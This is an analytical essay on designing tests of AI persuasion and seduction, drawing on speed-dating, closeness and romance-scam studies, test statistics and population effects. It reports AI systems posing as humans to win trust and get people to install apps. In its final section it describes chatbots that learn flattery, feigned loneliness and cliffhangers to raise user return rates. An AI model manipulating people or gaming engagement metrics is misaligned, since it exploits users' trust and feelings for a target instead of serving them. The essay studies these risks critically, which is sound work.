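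In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence, The Decoder reported. The phrase could mean persuading better than any human, or persuading almost anyone. OpenAI used "superhuman" for its critical level, which requires persuading almost anyone. Hackenburg's AI won over just under half of opponents, more than any group of humans did. That is some evidence of superhuman persuasion in the first sense, at least for typed arguments about policy, but it is far from persuading almost anyone.

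Some sceptics argue that no fixed benchmark could settle the question in either sense. Persuading someone to scroll for another ten seconds is very different from persuading them to betray a friend, and a score on one is weak evidence about the other. An AI with enough money could persuade many people by bribing them, but it would be odd to call it superhuman for that reason. Real persuaders also face opponents who argue back, and developers could train a model to do well on any test they had seen.

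Most of these objections are reasons to specify the test better. Researchers can name the action and what people give up by taking it, and report results separately for small and large requests. They can give the AI and its human competitors the same budget, or ban payments altogether. They can let an opponent respond to both, and use new people and unseen issues in each round, as Ng proposes to do with unseen work. An experiment could refute the claim that an AI is "superhuman at getting British adults to change their vote in a 15-minute chat". That claim is much narrower than "superhuman at persuasion", which the sceptics are right to say no single score could establish.

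Slow persuasion is harder to test. Cult leaders and con artists may manipulate someone for months, cutting them off from friends and gradually changing what they want. Researchers couldn't ethically copy the worst of this, and even a harmless six-month study would cost far more than a test based on a short chat. By the time the study ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

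## Seduction: what would count as success, and with whom

Seducing someone usually takes longer than changing their mind about a policy, and the result is a feeling that nobody else can check. The Hacker News reader who wanted AGI to "seduce someone" left almost every part of the test undefined. But psychologists have measured attraction between strangers for decades, and some have recently measured how close people feel to an AI, so a tester doesn't have to guess at the missing parts.

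### Four possible criteria

Suppose a woman chats with a suitor and then tells a researcher that she finds him attractive. She agrees to have dinner with him but later cancels. He succeeded if the criterion was reported attraction or agreement to meet, and failed if it was a declared attachment or a lasting relationship.

| Criterion | Who reports it, and when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attraction | The person, minutes after the conversation | Whether the feeling lasts or leads to anything |
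| Agreement to meet | Anyone who sees the reply, on the spot | Why the person agreed, and whether they turn up |
| Declared attachment | The person, after days or months | Whether they mean it |
| Lasting relationship | The couple, after a year or more | How much of it they owe to the suitor's charm |

Reported attraction is the easiest measure to collect. In the speed-dating experiments in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017), students rated each partner immediately after a four-minute date. They scored from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they really liked the partner, felt sexually attracted to them and would probably say yes to them. The average score was about 5, so a pass mark of 5 would count roughly half of ordinary speed dates as seductions.

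Agreement to meet is easier to observe, but people accept invitations because they are polite, curious or bored, and married people may refuse someone they find very attractive. An AI also can't meet anyone in person. A tester could instead ask people at the end of a week which partner they would like to keep talking to, which works whether the partner is a human or a machine.

When the suitor is a chatbot, a user who types "I love you" may mean it or may knowingly be playing a game. A confidential questionnaire would help to tell which, although some people would be too embarrassed to admit that they loved a machine.

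A lasting relationship is a poor test of seduction, even though it is closest to what most people want from romance. Couples also stay together because of children, money and habit. And many seducers, like Casanova, don't want a lasting relationship, so the test would count them as failures even when they succeed at what they set out to do.

The timing of the measurement matters for every criterion except the last. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) followed 208 single people for seven months as their interest in potential partners rose and fell. The participants made 7,179 reports about 1,065 potential partners, or about seven on each. A tester with that many reports could see when interest peaked and how long it lasted, whereas a single questionnaire at the end of the best evening would overstate the suitor's success.

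Even with perfect timing, none of the four criteria shows whether the person would have felt the same anyway. Someone lonely who has just joined a dating site might fall for the next pleasant person who writes. The tester therefore needs a comparison group that talks to a pleasant partner who isn't trying to charm them, just as persuasion experiments use a control conversation. If 30 people in 100 become attached to the suitor and 22 in 100 to the ordinary partner, the suitor's efforts account for only 8 of the 30.

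### Looks, voice and text

The original list of tasks included both seduction and plumbing. One reader in the thread copied by Frontpage asked whether seduction is a cognitive task at all, since it often involves physical factors. Another thought it would require a human form, or at least video.

The speed-dating data support the readers' doubts. People's ratings of their own looks were among the most consistent predictors of how much their partners desired them. After the dates, the partners' ratings of those people's looks were among the best predictors. So a face-to-face test would measure looks as well as social skill, and a machine without a body couldn't take part.

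If the test allows photographs, an AI could send a generated picture of an extremely attractive person while its human competitor had to use a photograph of himself. If the AI won, we wouldn't know whether people had fallen for its conversation or the picture. To prevent this, the tester could give both suitors the same photograph or allow only text.

A text-only test is a reasonable way to measure the cognitive part of seduction. People fell in love through letters long before computers existed, and a suitor who can only write still has to notice what the other person cares about, be funny, remember what they said yesterday and judge when to reveal something personal. Most of these abilities are cognitive by any ordinary definition.

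But restricting the test to text changes which humans are the best competitors. A man who does well at parties because of his voice and smile may write dull messages, so beating him by text is weak evidence of who would do better in a bar. A text-only test also leaves out the in-person meeting that human suitors eventually face, where the other person may lose interest within a minute. A tester who allows only text should report the result as "seduction by text", even if the forecast sets aside the advantages of being human.

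### What happens when strangers ask

The best-known human success rates come from experiments that Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield ran in 1978 and 1982 and published in 1989. Students approached strangers of the opposite sex on an American campus, said they found them very attractive, and asked them either to go out that night, to come to the student's apartment, or to go to bed with the student.

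*Gender differences in receptivity to sexual invitations* (Kunz and Greitemeyer, 2024) repeated the experiment in two preregistered studies with 240 people. *Gender Differences in Human Mate Preferences* (Brohmer, Gül and Korda) gives the acceptance rates for the original and for the replication, which took place in Austria.

| Request | Men, original | Women, original | Men, replication | Women, replication |
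|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | 50% | 56% | 40% | 15% |
| A visit to the apartment | 69% | 6% | 38% | 10% |
| Sex | 75% | 0% | 28% | 5% |

These rates run from 0% to 75%, so "as often as humans succeed" doesn't set a specific threshold until the tester names the request and the people who receive it. At the replication's rates for the date request, a group of 80 men and 20 women would accept 35% of the time, and a group of 20 men and 80 women 20% of the time. An AI that persuaded 30% to go on a date would beat the human rate only in the second group.

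The original samples were small. Brohmer and colleagues give a total of 97 people, or about 16 for each combination of sex and request. If 16 women out of 16 refuse sex, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 17%, so the replication's 5% doesn't contradict the original 0%. The fall in women's acceptance of dates, from 56% to 15%, is too large to attribute to small samples. According to Stewart-Williams, in *Who's More Likely to Say Yes to an Offer of Sex*, Kunz and Greitemeyer concluded that receptivity to such offers had "dramatically decreased". But the studies were also done in different countries, so time may not be the only cause.

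The people approached in the original experiments were not a random sample of students either. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2019), five women and four men made the approaches, and they had instructions to choose only people they found attractive and would be willing to sleep with. Attractive people may get more offers and be harder to please, so the rates might have been different with randomly chosen strangers. With only four male askers, one unusually charming or alarming man could also have changed the women's results.

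In other studies, the acceptance rate depended on who asked and who answered. Hald and Hogh-Olesen (2010), in *Receptivity to sexual invitations from strangers of the opposite gender*, sent moderately attractive people to proposition 173 men and 216 women. Women were more likely to accept if they found the man more attractive, but the asker's looks made no significant difference to men. Both sexes were much more likely to accept if they were single. *Receptivity to casual sexual requests* (2021) found that people agreed more often when the asker was more attractive and when they themselves were more open to casual sex.

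Recording only yes or no also hides differences between refusals. Stewart-Williams reports that most of the men who refused sex in the original study were apologetic, and some asked if they could take up the offer another time. A test that recorded only what happened that night would count their refusals as failures, just like those of the women who asked the stranger what was wrong with him.

These experiments involve very little seduction, since the asker says two sentences and the other person replies. They mostly measure how willing people already are, so they are more useful as a control condition than as a standard of skill. If 40% of men accept a date from a stranger who simply asks, an AI that reaches 45% after an hour of charming conversation has added only five percentage points. Reaching 45% with women would be a gain of 30 points, because only 15% of them accepted when simply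 asked.

### Choosy people, popular people and particular pairs

A suitor's success with one person can have three explanations. The person may like almost everyone, almost everyone may like the suitor, or the two may suit each other in particular. Researchers can separate these explanations if everyone meets several people.

Suppose the average rating at a speed-dating event is 5 out of 9. Anna gives her dates 4 on average, one point below the event's average, and Ben receives 6 on average, one point above it. We would then expect Anna to give Ben a 5. If she gives him an 8, the extra three points come from something particular to Anna and Ben, or from measurement error.

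Joel and colleagues did this with 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007, each of whom had about twelve dates. One or two weeks before the event, the students completed a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values, looks and partner preferences. The researchers then used random forests, which combine thousands of decision trees, to predict each part of desire from more than 100 of these answers. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions and can pick up combinations, such as someone who prefers outgoing partners meeting an outgoing partner.

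| Part of romantic desire | Share of all variation in desire | How much of that part the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| How much someone desires their dates in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much their dates in general desire them | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| What is particular to the pair | 31–36% | Almost none |

Measurement error accounts for the remaining variation. Combining the columns gives an estimate that the questionnaires predicted only about 7% or 8% of the differences in who desired whom. Most of the models predicted the part of desire specific to a pair slightly less accurately than treating every couple as average would have.

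The method could detect chemistry, so that wasn't why the models failed. When Joel and colleagues gave the models the students' impressions from after each date, the models predicted 16% to 29% of the part that was particular to the pair, and a feeling of chemistry was the best predictor. This information was available only after the pair had talked for four minutes.

The result has limits. The students were of similar age and background, and Joel and colleagues suggest that a more varied group might show some predictable matching, for example by age. A very large study might also detect thousands of effects too small for this one to find. And each couple met only once, so an apparent special connection may partly reflect the moment, such as a good joke or Anna's tiredness by her eleventh date. Some of those connections might disappear if the couples met again the next day.

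Asking people what they want wouldn't solve the problem either. Brohmer and colleagues describe a survey of 10,358 people in 43 countries, which found only small to medium correlations between the qualities people said they wanted and those they saw in their actual partners. So an AI that plays exactly the partner someone describes might not attract them much.

### Is there a general skill of seduction?

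The speed-dating results somewhat support the idea of a general skill, because some people were consistently more desired than others. But this popularity reflects looks as well as skill, and it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in desire. So even the most popular suitors would likely fail with many people.

We can estimate how often if we assume that desire follows a bell curve and that popularity accounts for exactly a quarter of its variation. A dater of average popularity gets an above-average rating from half of their dates. Someone more popular than 98% of daters gets one from about 88%. If success instead means a rating in the top tenth of all ratings, the average dater succeeds with about 7% of dates and the very popular one with about 37%. (The rates for the popular dater may be a little too low, because some of the remaining variation is measurement error.)

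By the stricter criterion, someone who could attract 37% of randomly assigned strangers would be an extraordinary human seducer. A test that required AI to seduce almost anyone would set a standard that people don't meet, at least in four minutes. A person's reputation as a seducer may also come from skill at choosing people who are likely to say yes, which would inflate his success rate in any test that let him choose whom to approach.

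An AI that chats by text has an advantage over a human suitor like Ben, who brings the same face, voice and history to every date. It can be a shy engineer with Anna and a sarcastic musician with someone else. If it could work out which character suited each person, it could exploit the largest of the three parts of desire. The speed-dating study suggests that it couldn't work this out from a questionnaire, so it would have to adapt during the conversation. An experiment could measure the benefit of adapting by randomly assigning people to an AI with a fixed character or one that adapts.

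### Closeness after fifteen minutes

Experiments on friendship provide some evidence about seduction by AI, because people usually have to feel close to a suitor before they become attached. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) reports two such experiments with 492 German students. Each student exchanged written answers to a series of questions with a partner for about fifteen minutes. All the students were heterosexual, and the researchers gave them partners of the same gender to keep the exchanges friendly rather than romantic.

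Before the student arrived, six other students had already written the human partner's answers in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written the AI partner's answers while playing six fictional students. In the first experiment, the researchers told all 322 participants that they were talking to a person. Half answered small-talk questions and half more personal ones. They then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with different amounts of overlap.

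| Questions | Average closeness to human partner | Average closeness to AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal | 3.85 | 4.48 |

The AI's lead on personal questions was statistically significant, but the humans' lead in small talk was not. Before the study, Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that humans would have a bigger advantage on personal questions than in small talk. The AI probably did better on personal questions because it revealed more about itself. Its answers contained a higher share of words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers contained more such words.

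The AI's lead is modest when we compare individuals. If we randomly pick one person who answered personal questions with the AI and another who answered them with a human, the first has about a 60% chance of having felt closer to their partner. Most of the increase in closeness came from the exercise itself. Between the introductions and the end of the personal questions, closeness rose by 1.33 points with the AI and by 1.07 with a human. Without human partners in the study, we might have credited the AI with the whole 1.33 points, although about four fifths of that increase would have happened with an ordinary student.

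The design also removed much of what makes someone charming. Because the answers were fixed in advance, neither the AI nor the humans could joke or ask about what the participant had just written. Only six people supplied the human answers, with instructions to answer each question within about 90 seconds. The experiment shows that an AI's written self-disclosure can make people feel closer than that of a few ordinary students, but this is far from showing that it can seduce people better than a practised flirt.

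The second experiment separated the effect of the AI label from the effect of the words. The researchers correctly told some participants in advance that their partner was an AI, and told others the same thing although a human had written the answers. People who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter replies, but their closeness still rose by about a point. Kleinert and colleagues think people were less motivated to make an effort with a machine. Anyone who measures an AI's charm should expect a lower score if people know it is an AI.

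### A week of messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) gave partners more time in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They were studying romance scams, in which criminals build emotional trust for weeks or months before asking for money. For seven days, 22 participants texted two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both were people, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training.

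At the end of the week, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007), most clearly on emotional trust. Participants also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%, or about 10 and 4 people out of 22. This criterion is useful because it records what people did, but the two requests were not equivalent. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. Gressel and colleagues could have ruled this out by having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants.

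The numbers are also small. Each participant received both requests, so the evidence comes from those who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, then six people obeyed only the AI and none obeyed only the human. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one or more of the four refused the AI, that figure rises to 7% or more.

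The success rate also depends on how we count people who dropped out. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to lack of time or interest. That is a good reason to exclude them from a study of trust, but in a test of seduction, losing the target's interest is a failure. If we count everyone who withdrew as a refusal, the AI's success rate falls to 31% and the humans' to about 13%.

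The researchers kept all the conversations platonic, so even a much larger study of this kind wouldn't answer the central question about seduction. Installing a free app is a small favour, and Gressel and colleagues warn that their rate doesn't predict how many people would hand over money. The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, and the desperation of those forced to do the work. The study is reasonable evidence that an AI can earn more trust by text than lightly trained people can, but weak evidence about anything more intimate.

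### Why love stories give no success rate

People have written about falling in love with a chatbot, including some who understood how language models work. If "seduce someone" means seducing at least one person, one sincere account is enough, and AI passed that test some time ago. The account may also help explain why the attachment grew, for example because the chatbot never got tired or ended the conversation.

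But we can't calculate a success rate from such accounts without knowing how many attempts there were. A thousand accounts would mean a rate of 10% if 10,000 people had held similar conversations, and 0.1% if a million had. People who chatted for an evening and felt nothing rarely write about it, so we can't count the failures by collecting more accounts.

Surveys of romantic attachment to chatbots can supply the missing number, as long as they ask about attempts. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 adults, 150 say they have tried a romantic chatbot and 30 of those say they have loved one. A newspaper could report the share of people who have had an AI romance as 15% (adults who tried one), 3% (adults who loved one) or 20% (those who tried one and loved it). The 20% is closest to a success rate, but it describes people who went looking for romance with a machine. The rate would probably be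 much lower among people who hadn't.

Such a survey also misses anyone who fell in love with an AI they believed was a person, since they would report a human relationship. And it has no human baseline. We would need to know how many of the same people would have fallen in love with a human stranger who wrote to them just as often.

### Consent and disclosure

An experiment could supply the missing data on failures, but the most realistic version would wrong its participants. If researchers hide that the suitor is an AI, some participants may fall in love with someone who doesn't exist. They might tell the suitor secrets or turn down a real partner, and the researchers couldn't undo that the way they can refund the £50 in an experiment on giving away money.

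Even friendly conversation raised this problem. Kleinert and colleagues emailed participants the truth two weeks after data collection ended, so people who took part on the first day believed in their new acquaintance for almost four months. Gressel and colleagues told participants immediately after the study. Their ethics board approved the deception partly because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, and the researchers screened people for distress and reviewed the chats twice a day. They report no harm, but one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

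An ethics board would be unlikely to approve the same design for romance. Gressel and colleagues kept their study to seven days partly to limit emotional attachment, but a seduction test counts attachment as success, so the researchers would hurt more people the better the AI did. A paid human suitor who pretends to be in love also deceives people, so the human side of the comparison needs consent as much as the AI side.

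Researchers could instead recruit volunteers and tell them everything, but that would change what the test measures. People who sign up to let a machine court them are probably lonelier than most people or more curious about the experience. They also know that the machine has been told to charm them, which may make some wary and lead others to play along. Kleinert and colleagues' second experiment suggests that labelling the suitor as an AI would reduce closeness even if its words stayed the same.

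Whether this makes the disclosed test worse depends on the claim. The disclosed test suits a claim about how many people could become attached to a companion app, because the app's customers know that it is an AI. Someone who worries about romance scams needs to know what happens when people are deceived, and will probably have to rely on milder substitutes such as trust between friends.

A compromise would be to tell volunteers that some of their partners are AI systems and that all are playing a part. Nobody would be deceived about the nature of the experiment. But volunteers would spend much of the time guessing which partners were machines, and they would suspect some of the humans. A human suitor mistaken for a chatbot may do worse than he would on an ordinary date, so an AI could match him in the experiment without being as attractive as he is outside it.

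## A test written out in full: how rule and population change the verdict

Researchers can avoid most of the harm of a seduction experiment by asking only whether someone who has chatted with a stranger wants to talk to them again. This doesn't require anyone to fall in love, and software can record the answer. The test below is invented, but it specifies every part that "seduce someone" leaves undefined.

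| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Chat with a stranger so that they want to chat again, without romance, gifts or requests for money |
| Success criterion | The participant asks for a second, unpaid conversation with the same partner the next evening, and joins it |
| Judge | The participant, whose choice the chat software records |
| Required rate | At most 2 percentage points below the human partners' average |
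| Target population | British adults who can chat in written English, invited at random |
| Comparator | 700 people with a year's experience of a job that involves talking to strangers, who get £20 an hour, a bonus for each participant who returns, and ten conversations each |
| Conditions | 20 minutes of text, with no limit on typing speed; the AI may cost no more than the human partner's pay |
| What participants are told | Before they agree to take part: some partners are AI systems, and all of them want people to return. Before the chat: which kind of partner they have |

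The second conversation is unpaid because people's opinion of a partner can be a poor guide to what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with an AI, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI was rated about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for both its trustworthiness and how convincing its advice was. But people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could easily be chance. The AI's higher ratings didn't come with larger donations, though this wasn't a failure by the AI, since nobody had asked the advisers to raise donations.

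Participants may also not believe what the researchers tell them. Maier and colleagues promised that the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it was a person. If suspicion makes people less friendly, the AI has an unfair advantage. The main results stayed the same when the researchers looked only at people who believed the promise, but those people may have had livelier partners. In this test, human partners could prove they are human with a live picture of their hands typing a word the participant has just chosen.

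The closest real counterpart to the test is the experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). People chatted for five minutes about an emotional experience with a randomly assigned AI or human stranger, knowing which it was, and then rated how much they wanted to continue. The researchers excluded about 23% of the people assigned to human conversations and 11% of those assigned to the AI, because their partner dropped out, they had technical problems, or either side sent fewer than three messages. They report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference. But the test here counts everyone who starts a chat, because someone who loses interest after two messages is the kind of failure that a test of whether people return should count.

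Shi and colleagues' software also switched people to the AI if no human partner was free within three minutes, so the AI may have received more of the people who joined at quiet times. To avoid this, the researchers should wait until a human partner is free before randomly assigning each person to the human or the AI.

### Five rules for passing

The required rate in the table is one possible rule. Let a(i) be the chance that the AI brings back person i, and let A and H be the average rates for the AI and the human partners across the target population. A(g) and H(g) are the same averages within subgroup g.

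| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Successes ≥ 1 | At least one person comes back |
| Threshold | A > r | The AI's average rate is above a fixed number r |
| Parity | A ≥ H | The AI's average is at least equal to the humans' |
| Breadth | a(i) ≥ c for at least a share s of people | The AI has a good enough chance with enough of the population |
| Every subgroup | A(g) ≥ H(g) for every g | The AI is no worse than the humans with any group |

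The breadth rule needs more data than the others, because one conversation with each person shows only the average. The researchers would have to give each person several new partners of the same kind, or assume that everyone in a group has the same chance.

The first rule is much too weak. An AI that succeeds with only 1% of people has a 95% chance of at least one success if it talks to 300 of them:

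1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

At a rate of one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 people, which is not many for a company that already has a popular chatbot.

Steve Newman points out in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* that the milestone "first published work of fiction written by an AI" was met in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, poems and imagined conversations by a simple program called Racter. Newman thinks the book would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it. A participant might likewise return to an AI once out of curiosity. The researchers could check by offering a third and fourth conversation, by which time some of the novelty should have worn off.

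A bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, raises the same problem. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, including writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and writing Oscar-calibre screenplays. A panel of judges decides whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

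One reader complained that the terms Marcus and Brundage published were unclear about repeatability, since a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke. The complaint is partly right. The legal brief task sets no success rate, and the suggested computing budget of about $1 million per task would pay for a great many attempts. But two other tasks, answering questions about new novels and writing long programs, must be done "reliably", and a footnote on turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Even that result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least 86%.

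The judges have broad discretion, so they could ask for more briefs. Marcus seems to want more than one success. In comments on GPT-6 Astra quoted in a Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, he says that no AI has succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knows. Some AI has surely written a brief that cites only real cases by now, so he must either want an AI to do this repeatedly or set a high standard for "persuasive".

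Requiring a system to succeed reliably, rather than just once, can change a test's result a great deal. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. Forecasters can specify how reliable a system must be. One forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* requires a system to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and to justify its decision reasonably in more than 90% of ambiguous cases.

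### One AI, three populations

Suppose that some people enjoy meeting strangers online and others don't, and call the first group receptive. The researchers ask about this before the chat, so that the conversation can't affect the answer. These return rates are invented:

| Group | Return to the AI | Return to a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive people | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 2.5% | 7.5% |

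If a share q of the population is receptive, the averages are:

A = 0.60q + 0.025(1 − q) = 0.025 + 0.575q

H = 0.40q + 0.075(1 − q) = 0.075 + 0.325q

The two averages are equal when 0.25q = 0.05, so the break-even point is q = 0.20, meaning 20% of people are receptive, and both averages are then 14%. The AI leads by 20 points with each receptive person and trails by 5 points with each of the others, so four of the others cancel out one receptive person.

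Perhaps 80% of the people who volunteer through an advertisement for an experiment on AI companions would be receptive, compared with only 10% of those reached by random invitations. The next table applies each rule to the AI in all three populations, with about 1,000 people in each trial. The threshold is 10%, and the breadth rule requires at least half of the people to have at least a 50% chance of returning. The table assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of returning and ignores sampling error.

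| | 10% receptive | 20% receptive | 80% receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's average | 8.25% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Humans' average | 10.75% | 14% | 33.5% |
| Once | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Threshold | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Parity | Fail | Pass (a tie) | Pass |
| Breadth | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Every subgroup | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The AI is the same in every column. A newspaper could truthfully report from the volunteer trial that the AI beat people by 15 points, although the AI would lose in a population where 10% are receptive.

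Changing the numbers in the breadth rule can also reverse the ranking of the AI and the humans. The human partners never pass the version in the table, because even receptive people have only a 40% chance of returning to them. But if the rule required a 5% chance with at least 90% of people, the humans would pass in all three populations and the AI in none, because unreceptive people have only a 2.5% chance of returning to the AI.

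Real results can depend on the population in a similar way. Before the chat, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger. People who had chosen the AI wanted to continue more if they got it than if they got a human, but there was no significant difference among people who had chosen a human. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups, which suggests that the difference came from the people rather than from what the AI wrote.

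Unlike the invented AI, this one didn't do measurably worse with either group. If that is right, there is no break-even point, and the AI's average lead shrinks as fewer people prefer AI. But the share of people who prefer AI depends on the question. In the two experiments, 70% and 63% of people preferred an AI to a stranger. In a separate month-long study, only 25% initially said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues. That question didn't specify a stranger, so people may have been thinking of a friend or a therapist.

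### How many people the test needs

If the true return rates are 14% for the AI and 10% for the humans, a small trial could easily miss the difference. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the power of the trial) of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

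(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.14 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,030

The terms 0.14 × 0.86 and 0.10 × 0.90 measure how much individual results vary. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a difference between 12% and 10% takes about 3,840 people in each group. Shi and colleagues planned for 64 in each group because they were looking for a much larger difference, half a standard deviation on a rating scale.

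The parity rule has a problem at any sample size, because an AI that is as good as the humans will score lower in about half of all trials. A tester can solve this with a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as no worse. The AI passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (AI score minus human score) lies above the negative of the margin.

Suppose 13% of people return to the AI and 14% to the humans, with 1,180 people in each group. The AI trails by one point, with an interval from 3.8 points behind to 1.8 points ahead. The AI passes if the margin is 4 points but fails if it is 2, so the tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results. A 4-point gap is large when the humans bring back only 14% of people, because an AI that brings back 10% loses more than a quarter of those who would have returned to the humans.

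As with the Turing test, a finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to pass. Of the people who had chosen a human in Shi and colleagues' study, 171 talked to the AI and 157 talked to a human. If groups of that size had return rates of around 14%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7.5 points, so an AI could lose half of the people a human would have brought back without the difference being statistically significant.

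If both rates are really 14%, the trial needs about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this within the specification's 2-point margin. The human group has to be larger because each partner talks to ten people, and a charming partner raises the rate for all ten. If differences between partners account for 5% of the variation in who returns, that group must be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, or about 6,850 people. The table therefore specifies 700 human partners, whose basic pay would come to about £47,000.

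Testing whether the AI does well in every subgroup requires an even larger total sample, because each subgroup needs a sample this large. Even then, an AI that was exactly as good as people in ten subgroups, with an 80% chance of passing in each, would pass in all ten only about 11% of the time. The tester should choose a few subgroups in advance, and only ones where a failure would matter.

### Choosing the population by purpose

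An employer who wants to replace a worker should test the AI on the people that worker deals with. If a charity employs staff to chat with lonely older people, it should invite its own clients to the test, in proportion to how often they use the service. It would learn very little from volunteers who enjoy talking to machines. The parity rule with a margin suits a business that cares only about its total number of returning customers. A charity that has promised to serve everyone has reason to use the subgroup rule, because the average could be high even if some clients stop writing.

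To measure the risk of misuse, researchers should test the AI on the people a misuser would pick. In the population that is 10% receptive, the AI does worse than humans on average. But a scammer who could identify the receptive people would succeed with 60% of them if he used the AI, compared with 40% if he used human accomplices.

The people most at risk are often the ones researchers shouldn't recruit. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychotherapy from their experiments on closeness. This protected vulnerable people, but the results may understate the effect on the people scammers most want to find. Researchers who run a safety test with healthy volunteers should treat the success rate as a possible underestimate, and they might learn more about vulnerable people from complaints and records of real cases.

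No single mix of people is right for comparing an AI's social skill with a person's. A random sample of adults is a reasonable default, but if half the country stopped liking chatbots, the AI's average could fall without any loss of skill. Publishing the rate for each group is better, because readers can then calculate the average for any mix. Since the AI label alone can make people feel less close to a partner, the researchers could also ask participants for consent to hide which partners are machines until the end.

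The definition of the population should also include a date. If the receptive share rose from 10% to 30%, the invented AI would overtake the humans without either becoming better company. The AI's average would rise from 8.25% to 19.75%, and the humans' from 10.75% to 17.25%.

Using AI may itself cause such a change. In Shi and colleagues' month-long study, run with OpenAI, people who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT became more likely to choose AI for discussing personal issues, up from 32% to 43%. The share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. (The researchers asked about the two separately, so people could choose both.)

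The shorter experiments suggest that human conversation can change preferences too. After one chat, the share of people who preferred AI for next time fell from 62% to 46% among those who had talked to a human, but barely changed among those who had talked to the AI, going from 68% to 70%. Researchers who test the same people every year would be measuring a population that their own test had changed.

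### When developers train for the test

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's bet thought this was a bigger problem for tests of AI than for tests of people, because companies compete to beat the latest test. Newman's example is chess, which people used as a measure of reasoning until programs learned to win by searching through possible moves. Training an AI to write proofs that a proof checker accepts is less of a problem, because an accepted proof is what the mathematician wanted.

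Returning is a sign of good company, but an AI could also bring people back by flattering them, stopping halfway through a story, or saying it will be lonely. Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbots more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer AI a month later. This is only a correlation, and people who already felt close to the chatbot may have drawn more affection from it. But a developer who rewarded a model for every returning user would probably get more validation and affection from it, whether or not they helped the user.

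Asking participants whether they felt manipulated could make a flattering AI look better. In Maier and colleagues' study, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The more an adviser seemed to agree with participants, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was.

New participants and secret topics would stop a developer from memorising the test, but the success criterion can't be secret. Companies can already count how often users come back, so a chatbot may have been trained for years to raise that number, even if nobody meant to cheat. The researchers could add an outcome that the developer doesn't train for, such as whether people are glad a month later that they spent the time, or whether they see their friends less often. If a new version has a higher return rate but fewer people are glad they spent the time,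 it is better at bringing people back but probably isn't better company. A company that sells subscriptions might not mind, because the return rate is the right measure for its purposes.
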